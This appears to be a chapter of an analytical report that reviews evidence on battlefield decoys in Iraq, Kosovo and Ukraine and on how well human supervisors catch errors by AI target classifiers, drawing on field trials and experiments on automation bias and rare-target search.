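The air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 are unusually well-documented cases of people attacking decoys and hidden targets. Aircrews reported what they had hit, and investigators later checked those reports against other evidence. Image classifiers played no part in choosing the targets, so the mistakes came from people and from the cameras and radars they relied on.

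### The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The American-led coalition knew of 28 fixed launchers and bombed the launch sites in the opening days, but Iraq fired all its missiles from vehicles. According to a RAND study, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, the fixed sites that aircraft hit on the first night were decoys, meant to draw attention away from the mobile launchers. The decoys deceived the coalition's planners by confirming their expectation that Iraq would use the fixed sites, as Heuer's work would predict.

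The mobile launchers were even harder to deal with. Iraq had realistic dummies, some from East Germany. It hid the real launchers in gullies and under highway bridges, and disguised supply vehicles as civilian buses. On the aircraft's infrared and radar displays, a launcher looked almost the same as an ordinary truck. Aircrews sighted mobile launchers on 42 occasions, but they could pick out the target well enough to release a weapon on only eight of them.

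After the war, senior American officers claimed that special forces teams on the ground had destroyed as many as a dozen launchers. The Pentagon's Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that aircraft might have destroyed a few, but "nowhere near the numbers reported during the war". It found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, because each supposed launcher could have been a good decoy, a truck or something else that looked similar. United Nations inspectors later found that Iraq still had up to 19 mobile launchers, though some of these may have been only parts. Subtracting that figure from the pre-war estimate of 36 launchers doesn't give the number destroyed, because the estimate was probably too low.

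The pattern of launches also casts doubt on the claims of the ground teams, which the survey's finding does not cover. The teams searched western Iraq, from which Iraq fired at Israel, but stayed out of the far south, from which it fired at Saudi Arabia. After the first week, Iraq fired at about the same rate from both areas.

It is unknown how much of this failure was due to decoys, because the survey could not distinguish attacks on dummies from attacks on passing trucks that pilots had misidentified. Speed also mattered. Iraqi crews had cut the time they needed to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to less than 30, while aircraft took 50 minutes or more to attack a target that British ground teams had found. The coalition also overstated its success where Iraq did not use dummies. *Operation Desert Storm*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that air attacks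 had done less damage to several major groups of targets than the Pentagon had told Congress.

### What NATO hit in Kosovo

The evidence from Kosovo is better because NATO tried to check every claim. During 78 days of bombing, aircrews reported just under 2,000 hits on tanks, guns and other mobile targets. NATO's investigators accepted a report if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or an inspection on the ground. Their totals were lower than the Pentagon's first figures but far higher than two other counts.

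| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. *Newsweek* took its figures from a draft report by a team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks. RAND's *Disjointed War* explains that NATO counted a "successful strike" when an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. A strike on a good dummy could therefore count as successful. If the second source was the cockpit video, it was a poor check on whether the tank was real, because it showed much the same picture that had convinced the pilot.

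According to The Independent, NATO investigators found wrecks for 26 of the 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns, and accepted another 67 claims on other evidence. They attributed 19 claims to double counting and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. Double counting caused about twice as many known errors as decoys did.

Decoys account for nine of the 162 claims that were not duplicates, or about 6%, if none of the 60 unconfirmed claims involved a decoy, and for 43% if all 60 did. This range holds only if the 93 accepted claims were all real vehicles and all different ones. According to a reply from *Newsweek*'s side, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigators could at first support only 77, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

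NATO's investigators identified only 25 strikes on decoys among 1,102 validated strikes on mobile targets, or about 2%. This figure appears in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), a defence of NATO's count by Rebecca Grant, who had worked as an Air Force consultant on the analysis of the campaign. The Air Force had an interest in showing that its pilots had hit real vehicles. Nine of the 25 decoys imitated tanks, though tanks made up less than a tenth of all claims, perhaps because a tank is more worth imitating than a truck.

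Press reports suggest that decoys worked better than this. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes a fake bridge that pilots "destroyed" many times, and dummies built from logs and wheels that supposedly drew more hits than the real weapons. NATO's figure covers only mobile targets, so the bridge is consistent with it, but the claim about the dummies contradicts it unless many of the hits on dummies were among the strikes that NATO could not confirm or had wrongly accepted.

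Decoys are also only one explanation for the missing wrecks. *Disjointed War* suggests that some weapons missed and that others caused damage that the Yugoslavs could repair on the spot. Grant argues that the Yugoslavs took their damaged vehicles home on about a hundred heavy transporters before the inspectors began work in July. But RAND's researchers believed that the Yugoslavs had few such transporters, and the team that searched for wrecks found no drag marks.

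Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show only nine fewer battle tanks over the year of the war but 21 more mortars, so bombing cannot have been the only thing that changed the numbers. RAND's researchers were also unsure how honestly Yugoslavia had reported them.

Hiding probably protected more Yugoslav vehicles than decoys did. Yugoslav forces spread out under trees and in villages, and clouds covered at least half the sky 72% of the time. NATO required pilots to identify a target positively before attacking, but generally kept them at medium altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Pilots often could not identify anything, even where reconnaissance had shown that Yugoslav forces were almost certainly present. The rule was meant to protect civilians, but it also let many real targets escape. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, also found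 that hiding in woods, towns and civilian traffic worked well in both wars, particularly for mobile missiles and small units.

Pilots also made deadly mistakes when nobody was trying to deceive them. Five of the ten incidents that killed the most civilians were attacks on transport routes or presumed military convoys. One, on the road between Djakovica and Decane, killed 73 people. A supervisor with an equally poor view could mistake a column of tractors for a military convoy, whether or not a classifier had suggested it was one.

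### Field trials with American crews

In a field trial, researchers know which targets are real, so they can count the errors. The US Army's 1999 manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* describes a joint test by the armed services, completed in 1995. Crews from a broad range of attack aircraft flew controlled attacks on military targets, first while the targets were unprotected and then after troops had hidden or camouflaged them or set up decoys. The test took place in desert, temperate and subarctic conditions.

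According to the manual, these measures "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when they included decoys. Crews also aimed less accurately. Each technique helped to some degree, and they worked in all three environments. But the manual gives no percentages, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, attributes the finding to "several studies" from the 1980s and 1990s. But the manual, written earlier, credits only the 1995 test and says that nobody had scientifically measured the effect until recently.

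A 1993 Army trial at Fort Hunter Liggett in California comes closer to separating what people can recognise from what they do in battle. It used dummies that imitated the appearance and heat of the M1 Abrams tank and the M2 Bradley fighting vehicle. In the first part, observers looked at a group of dummies from various distances, by day and night, through the Army's standard sights. The testers collected between 50 and 100 usable observations for each combination of distance, sight and lighting. The observers became worse at detecting and identifying objects as the distance grew.

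In the second part, a series of mock battles, a platoon of M1 tanks defended a position against a larger attacking force, sometimes with dummies beside the tanks. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), an analysis by an Army contractor, reports that a large fraction of the recorded shots were fired at dummies or other false targets, regardless of how well the crews could tell real tanks from decoys.

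The exact rates are in a classified annex, and some would be unreliable even if they were public, because they rest on few cases. There were between 2 and 60 cases for the attackers' tanks, depending on the type of target and whether the crew fired. BRTRC discarded the results for the attackers' fighting vehicles because there were too few.

In such a battle, it makes sense for a crew to fire at anything that might be a tank, because hesitating in front of a real one could get them killed, while firing at a dummy wastes only a shell and a few seconds. A crew that shot at a dummy may therefore not have been sure it was real. A supervisor far from the front can usually wait for a better view, and so may approve attacks on dummies less often than the trial suggests. This gap between crews and supervisors is smaller if the object looks like a missile launcher about to fire, because waiting is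 then more dangerous.

BRTRC also cites combat models in which decoys improved the defenders' loss exchange ratio, the number of enemy losses for each loss of their own, by 20% to 50%. Defenders who would otherwise have destroyed two vehicles for each one they lost would destroy between 2.4 and 3. Part of this benefit comes from wasted shots, but decoys can also make attackers change their route, stop to examine what they see, or mistake a real tank for a dummy and leave it alone. The last mistake is equivalent to a false veto. The 1993 trial did not record how often attackers changed their plans or how much longer they took to decide, so the models rest partly on assumptions.

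Robitaille mentions an even closer encounter in a 1987 NATO exercise, when a dummy of the type later tested in California misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away. This shows that a dummy can fool someone at short range, but we can't infer from one pilot how often it happens.

These trials are more than thirty years old. A drone operator today can often get much closer to a target than a jet pilot could, and may have minutes to study an object that a pilot would have passed in seconds. But dummies have also improved.

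### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys in large numbers, but most accounts describe what a decoy should do, with little about whether it worked. The decoys also differ in whom or what they are meant to deceive, and only some of them are evidence of how a supervisor would perform.

Russia's decoy drones are meant mainly to deceive radar. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones with armed ones in its attacks on Ukrainian cities and infrastructure. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types of decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source, so that a light drone looks like an armed Shahed on radar. According to media reports, half of the drones in these attacks have been decoys.

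The decoys are meant to make Ukraine waste its defences. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin says that decoys can drain stocks of interceptors, but does not say how many have been fired at them.

Cheaper weapons may make it less important to recognize decoys. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so if a Russian decoy costs close to $10,000, Ukraine can shoot it down for less than Russia spent on it, without finding out that it was unarmed. Similarly, a supervisor who checks for dummies saves more when each attack uses an expensive missile than when it uses a cheap drone, at least where no civilians are at risk.

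Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in their success. Maurin proposes designing decoys to confuse the enemy's automated systems as well as its commanders, but acknowledges that this effect is "not an observed result".

Maurin's best-documented deception fooled people. On 5 January 2025, in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a nearby trench. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening, but not which side held the trench. Two minutes later, the thermal camera on a Ukrainian drone showed two figures, followed by an unarmed third, leaving a bunker and starting to search the trench. The Russians had believed the call at least enough to send someone to look, and had given away their position. This is one participant's account of a single episode, but unlike in most stories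 about decoys, the deceivers could watch their victims react.

In a more recent example, Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia had put mannequins in trenches. The mannequins could have been meant to fool a drone's pilot or its software. Confusingly, the article's summary warns that "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, although the headline is about Ukrainian drones. The summary describes this mistake only as a possibility. A pilot with a thermal camera might notice that an unheated mannequin is as cold as the trench around it, but a pilot with only an ordinary camera would lack that clue.

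Ukraine uses dummies on the ground to deceive Russian drone operators and their sensors. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* ("No Room for Error", 2026) describes false heat sources, fake radio transmitters and an armoured vehicle made of plywood and canvas. In its opening scene, an operator looks at a screen with several targets and knows that only two are real. The article contains no example of an operator falling for a dummy, which is unsurprising because the newspaper is owned by the Russian state and the article celebrates a commander who has just received a medal.

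According to the article, operators who recognise a decoy leave it for later and then use it to train new pilots. A beginner typically flies a captured drone around an area looking for soldiers, and attacks the dummy if none appear before the battery runs low. A video of a Russian drone hitting a plywood vehicle therefore doesn't prove that the dummy deceived anyone, and counting such videos could lead someone to greatly overestimate how often decoys work.

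A decoy can also protect a real weapon by ending the search for it. The American manual advises troops to place a decoy close enough to the real target that the enemy thinks it has found the target, but far enough away that an attack on the decoy will not damage the real one. A supervisor who recognizes a decoy and rejects the nomination therefore still needs to look for a real launcher, which may be hidden nearby where the classifier has nominated nothing.

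### What gives a decoy away

Operators who claim to recognise decoys say they look at much more than the object itself. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, people wear paths around a real position, however well they hide it. Its generator gives off heat, a tablet screen glints in night-vision equipment, and drones take off from it. No single sign is decisive, and the operators attack when they find several in the same place.

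Dummies often lack such signs of activity. Robitaille notes that they often do not produce heat that varies as a real vehicle's does. Some Serbian decoys in 1999 stood where no roads ran, and a bridge that no road leads to should make an analyst suspicious, however well built it is.

This supports the case for human supervision, because most of these signs lie outside the box that a classifier draws around an object. An operator who has watched a field for a week could reject even a perfect copy, but a supervisor who sees one picture for a few seconds lacks that history. Software could in principle also compare pictures from different days, so this advantage need not be unique to people.

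The signs can also mislead, because armies train soldiers to remove them. The American manual tells troops to keep to existing tracks and to sweep away new ones with branches. A field without tracks may therefore contain either a dummy or a real launcher whose crew followed this advice, and a supervisor who treats missing tracks as proof of a dummy will veto attacks on the best-hidden real launchers.

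Decoy makers are adding signs of real equipment that earlier decoys lacked. Robitaille describes an inflatable rocket launcher, made by the company Inflatech, that has built-in heat sources and imitates the real launcher on radar. Another company, GaardTech, makes robotic decoys that move. A crew's daily routine is harder to imitate because people or machines have to keep up the act for days.

The manual also recommends making a decoy slightly more conspicuous than the real target. An operator might reasonably distrust anything that is too easy to find, although it could also be real equipment that a careless crew failed to hide well.

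### Why the records give no failure rate

To calculate how often decoys fool people, we need to know how many decoys people examined as well as how many they attacked. NATO identified 25 strikes on decoys in Kosovo. The pilots' error rate would be 50% if they had examined 50 decoys, but only 5% if they had examined 500. No published count of the decoys they examined and rejected shows which rate is closer to the actual one.

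The count of attacks may also leave out the best deceptions, since crews often never learn that a decoy fooled them. If the Yugoslavs cleared away the pieces of a convincing dummy, the crew's claim of a hit may be one of the 60 that NATO could not confirm. Strike records are even less useful for measuring successful camouflage, because a crew that never sees a tank has nothing to report.

The records also contain no information on how a classifier would have done with the same objects, so they cannot be used to measure how much the errors of people and software overlap.

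Armed forces could compare a current classifier with people by running it on stored cockpit and drone video of targets that later inspections had identified. But they would have to include the objects that people had looked at and left alone. NATO's count includes only decoys that pilots attacked, so the human error rate on those 25 decoys is 100% by definition. A classifier that rejected only ten of them would seem better than the pilots, even if the pilots had correctly ignored hundreds of other dummies that would have fooled it.

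## Whether people notice that a case is unusual

A supervisor who has a few seconds for each nomination cannot study them all closely, so must pick out the doubtful ones. Three different abilities can help. A supervisor looking at a striped Russian truck may recognise that it is a truck, notice that its markings are unusual, or know that the software is likely to misclassify it.

Supervisors can be good at recognising objects, noticing unusual cases or knowing the software's weaknesses without being good at the other two. Snow looks ordinary to a Ukrainian operator, who may not realise that a classifier was trained mostly on summer pictures. A truck loaded with furniture may look strange to the operator but cause the classifier no difficulty. A dummy launcher that closely copies a real one may look ordinary to everybody, so even a supervisor who notices everything that looks unusual would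 give it no extra time. If supervisors had time to examine everything properly, they would only need to recognise objects. They usually don't, so they also need to notice unusual cases or know the software's weaknesses.

### Recognising a strange object

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot people in short films. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission with a remote-controlled weapon, which the gunner operated from a shelter 500 metres away. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger walked into view and produced an object near the end. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The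 trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they fired by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot a person with a rifle or gun and to spare a person with a camera or phone.

Some clips carried text labels like those a target classifier produces, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing in the camera clips and the stranger's gender in the phone clips. This made 24 versions, and each trainee saw 12. In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that everything had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second round with 27 new trainees.

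The trainees decided correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. Most of their mistakes were in clips with the rifle or the camera. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers sometimes come across objects that are new to them and to their software.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues separated the effects of the object, clothing and label by fitting a statistical model to the decisions. Their base case was a person in military clothing with a rifle and an incorrect label, for which the model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision in clear footage and 87% in blurred footage. Changing only the rifle to the camera cut the chance to 32% in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage, so the model predicts that most trainees would shoot the person holding the camera.

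The phone caused far fewer errors than the camera. Replacing the gun with the phone lowered the modelled chance of a correct decision from 92% to 86% in clear footage, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and from 96% to 74% in blurred footage. This suggests the camera's odd shape caused the errors, but the camera and the phone appeared in different scenes, and no clip showed an ordinary camera. The briefing had also described the area as hostile, and some trainees said the people in the films behaved too obviously like enemies. They may have expected a weapon before they saw the camera.

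The paper's figures indicate that the trainees were too ready to shoot, although its text says they tended to hesitate before firing. According to the text, trainees watching clear footage decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. If about half of the people were armed, as in the full set of clips, those figures would average 82.5%, well above the actual 77.6%. They would also be hard to reconcile with the poor results for the camera. The chart's caption instead sorts the percentages by what the trainees did, and this version fits. On that reading, trainees who held fire in the clear clips were right 96.1% of the time, while those who fired were right only 68.9% of the time. To get 77.6% right overall, they must have fired in roughly two-thirds of the clips.

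The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, but the second round was too small to rule out a large effect. For the rifle in blurred footage, the statistical model estimated an 87% chance of a correct decision with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, and even this gap of almost 18 percentage points was not significant. The model also averaged the effect of the labels over the rifle and camera clips, so it cannot show whether a correct label on the camera stopped anyone from shooting.

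People can do much better when low-confidence decisions are marked for them. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, gave 130 people 18 seconds to check each set of 15 animal pictures that software had labelled. Five labels in each set were wrong, and a yellow border marked each of these as a low-confidence decision. Some participants saw mislabelled cats and dogs, which the software had learned to classify, while the others saw mislabelled squirrels and other small mammals, which it had not.

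On average, participants corrected 4.57 of the five errors (91%) on cats and dogs and 4.25 of the five (85%) on other animals. Harris and colleagues say this small difference may be spurious. They also suggest that people may have become complacent with the squirrels, since they made each correction about half a second faster.

This result covers only recognition, because yellow borders marked the doubtful pictures and the instructions had already explained that the software could classify only cats and dogs. A supervisor who sees a squirrel labelled "dog" with high confidence gets no such help. Squirrels are also familiar to people, unlike the Australian camera, so the experiment shows how well people correct software on things that they know but the software cannot classify.

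### Noticing that something is strange

After each clip, the Australian trainees said whether they felt they had made the right decision. Large majorities said they had, even when they were wrong, and they were more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did not ask whether the camera view had looked odd, so this is only indirect evidence about noticing. A supervisor who feels sure has little reason to ask for a second look or another camera angle, so if supervisors behave like these trainees, a rule to pause when in doubt will miss many of their mistakes.

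Experts can also overlook something strange while looking straight at it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at where it was.

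Each radiologist had only one chance to see the gorilla, and finding it was not part of the task. With so few radiologists, the true share who would miss it could be from about 63% to 95%. The result is most relevant to a supervisor who is checking for one thing and needs to notice another, such as an ambulance parked beside a missile launcher. It is less relevant when the unusual object is the object being checked. The American weapons officer over Kosovo, for example, noticed the church steeple while checking whether it was a radar.

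### Why people miss what they rarely see

People also miss things they know about and are looking for if those things seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the figures from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it. When half of the images contained the item people were searching for, they missed it 7% of the time, compared with 30% when only one image in a hundred contained it.

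Untrained people in other experiments missed 40% or more of rare items, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare.

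For a supervisor who reviews nominations, the rare item is a wrong nomination, although in Maven's early days more than half of its detections were incorrect. As the software improves, errors become rarer and the supervisor may miss a larger share of them. At the rates from Wolfe's experiment, a supervisor reviewing 1,000 nominations would miss 35 errors if 500 nominations were wrong, and 3 if only 10 were wrong. The better software would still lead to fewer wrong attacks, but each wrong nomination would be over four times as likely to get past the supervisor.

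Decoys may therefore be more likely to go unnoticed when an enemy uses only a few. If the enemy uses many more, supervisors should start to catch a larger share, provided they learn that decoys have become common.

Psychologists disagree about why rarity has this effect. Early research attributed it to response bias, meaning that people become less willing to report a find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when items are rare, people find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there.

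Some of this shift is sensible. Suppose the supervisor from the earlier example, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, treats approving a decoy as exactly as bad as rejecting a real target. If half of the nominations are decoys, the supervisor makes the fewest mistakes by approving about 11% of the decoys. If one nomination in a hundred is a decoy, the best policy is to approve about 72% of them, because a stricter supervisor would reject too many real targets. A supervisor can therefore miss most of the rare decoys while paying full attention. If the rare errors were ambulances instead of decoys, approving one would be worse than rejecting a real target, and the supervisor should be stricter.

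Response bias explains only some of the misses. Eye-tracking studies found that people look at fewer objects in each image when the item is rare, so they never see some of the items. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's thoughts drift away from a task in which almost nothing happens. Unlike a change in response bias, searching less of the image or letting one's mind wander does not improve the supervisor's decisions.

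The effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which the target items were common and people learned whether they had been right. This remedy also increased false alarms, which for a supervisor would mean more false vetoes.

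Later researchers had some success in reducing the effect by mixing test cases into the work (probe trials), motivating people, or giving them false feedback. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare items faster and more accurately when different items earned different rewards, although how often an item appeared still mattered more than its reward. This fits the idea that people partly weigh the consequences of each mistake. A force could apply this by making clear to supervisors that approving an attack on an ambulance is far worse than losing a truck.

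*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast-screening images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Cancer screening is a demanding comparison because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. Decoys may be much more common than that on some battlefields, which would weaken the effect.

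### Knowing where the machine will fail

A supervisor who knows the classifier's weaknesses can check the nominations it is likely to get wrong more closely, even if nothing about them seems strange. Several experiments have tested how people use software on cases unlike its training data, but they used court records, biographies and numerical predictions instead of military targets.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) set three tasks, each with 1,296 participants. In one, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

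The researchers created unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) cases by leaving certain people out of the training data. For the court task, they trained the software only on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar cases. For the reoffending task, the age cutoff was 26. For the profession task, they trained the software only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked without help, and the results below compare that group with the software.

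| Task | People, familiar cases | Software, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Software, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest or missed court date | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The software did worse on unfamiliar cases in every task. People also did worse on unfamiliar cases when judging defendants, and they did little better than chance on the younger defendants. They did better on short biographies than on long ones, but still worse than the software.

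Other participants had help from the software, either during training or throughout. On familiar cases they were less accurate than the software alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was usually smaller, and in the two tasks about defendants they were sometimes slightly more accurate than the software, but never by a statistically significant margin. Much of the narrowing came from the software getting worse, so it does not show that people did better on unfamiliar cases.

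In the court task, people agreed with the software's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at detecting the software's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but the same difference appeared among unaided participants, who never saw the predictions and so could not have been detecting mistakes. Their own errors coincided with the software's less often for young defendants. This lower overlap is still useful, and it does not depend on people knowing which cases are unusual.

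Seeing the software's answers reduced this advantage. People who saw the predictions for young defendants agreed with more of the wrong ones than people without help. Some participants could change a defendant's details and watch how the prediction changed. They accepted just as many wrong predictions as people with simpler explanations, although the researchers had hoped this feature would make them more critical.

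The experiment measured how accurately people made predictions and how often they agreed with the software, but not whether they noticed that a case was unusual. There was little for them to notice, because a 22-year-old defendant was unfamiliar only to the software. A supervisor who has never seen a classifier's training data faces the same problem when a common vehicle is missing from that data.

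Chiang and Yin (2021) found a more worrying result in *You'd Better Stop!*, a study of how people rely on software when its inputs change. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the software more for unfamiliar cases, even though it performed worse on them. One possible reason is that people also find these cases hard and look for help. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar about the biographies, where people agreed with the software slightly more often when the text was short. A supervisor who cannot make out a strange object may likewise depend on the classifier's label just when it is least reliable.

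In newer experiments, reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions by the right amount. The best adjustment was larger for cases unlike the training data. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases made adjustments that were too similar for the two kinds. Their answers were about two and a half times as far from the best ones as those of participants who saw only one kind.

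This suggests that people can learn how much to correct the software for unfamiliar cases but have trouble when they must also work out which cases those are. A supervisor normally sees a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. In a second experiment, a message that a case was unlike the training data reduced the distance from the best answer by 35% on average, and a message that a case was familiar reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. Because the messages told people which cases were unfamiliar, much as a novelty alarm would, the experiment shows that warnings help but not that people can recognize unfamiliar cases on their own.

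People can pick up some of this knowledge with practice. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants worked with medical software that showed a score based on whether each input resembled its training data. The researchers compared the inputs participants picked as high-scoring with the correct ones, which gives an idea of what participants had learned. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number of different items across the two. Two lists of seven items that share six score 0.75. Participants averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound recordings and 0.64 for data on body movements.

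These scores are well above chance if about half of the inputs were high-scoring, because picking half of the inputs at random would give about 0.33. People did best with images, which is encouraging for target supervisors. But the participants had a score to learn from, and it indicated which inputs the software could interpret, not which answers were wrong.

The Australian trainees had no such score, and they learned that the software could fail but not how to tell when. Many reported that after they caught the first wrong label, they stopped trusting the labels in later clips, including the correct ones.

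## Whether people act on their own judgement when a machine disagrees

A supervisor who has recognised a decoy still has to reject it, even if the classifier has labelled it "launcher" with high confidence. Supervisors can err through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice and leads to false vetoes.

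Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) stress in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term "automation bias" applies only if the person could have found contrary evidence. They also separate people who never look at that evidence from people who look at it and follow the machine anyway. For example, a supervisor might approve an attack on a plywood decoy launcher without studying the video, or might approve it despite noticing the plywood. If the video is too blurred to show the plywood, approving the attack is a mistake but not automation bias. Knowing what people could have checked also changes how we interpret some of the best-known cases of people trusting or ignoring machines.

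### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed with them in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right.

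In the first experiment, with 135 students, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% before they heard from the robot and 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Accuracy could fall below 50% because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

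The robot's appearance had little effect on whether people changed their minds. They did so as readily when the robot was on a screen as when it was in the room, and they did so 65.1% of the time when a machine only displayed its disagreement in a text box. A label on a targeting display might therefore be about as persuasive as a talking robot.

The symbol had gone, so participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Changing an answer can be sensible in that position, although Holbrook and colleagues describe these results as overtrust. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the person should expect the robot to be right in about 61% of their disagreements, and so should usually give way. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as better at the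 task than themselves, and nobody told them during the mission whether their answers were right. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds. One that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed in four or five, and the difference is too small to notice.

People who changed their answers had also been less sure of them. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a supervisor who can barely make out a distant object than about one who can clearly see a striped truck.

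Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring if a classifier nominates an ambulance as a target, though the researchers had primed participants with pictures of children and of drone strike damage. They also say their task did not model real military target identification.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had learned three features to look for, including the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice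 was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people most prone to automation bias. They estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time after AI advice, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. But a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so many could probably do little better than chance on their own.

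In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer.

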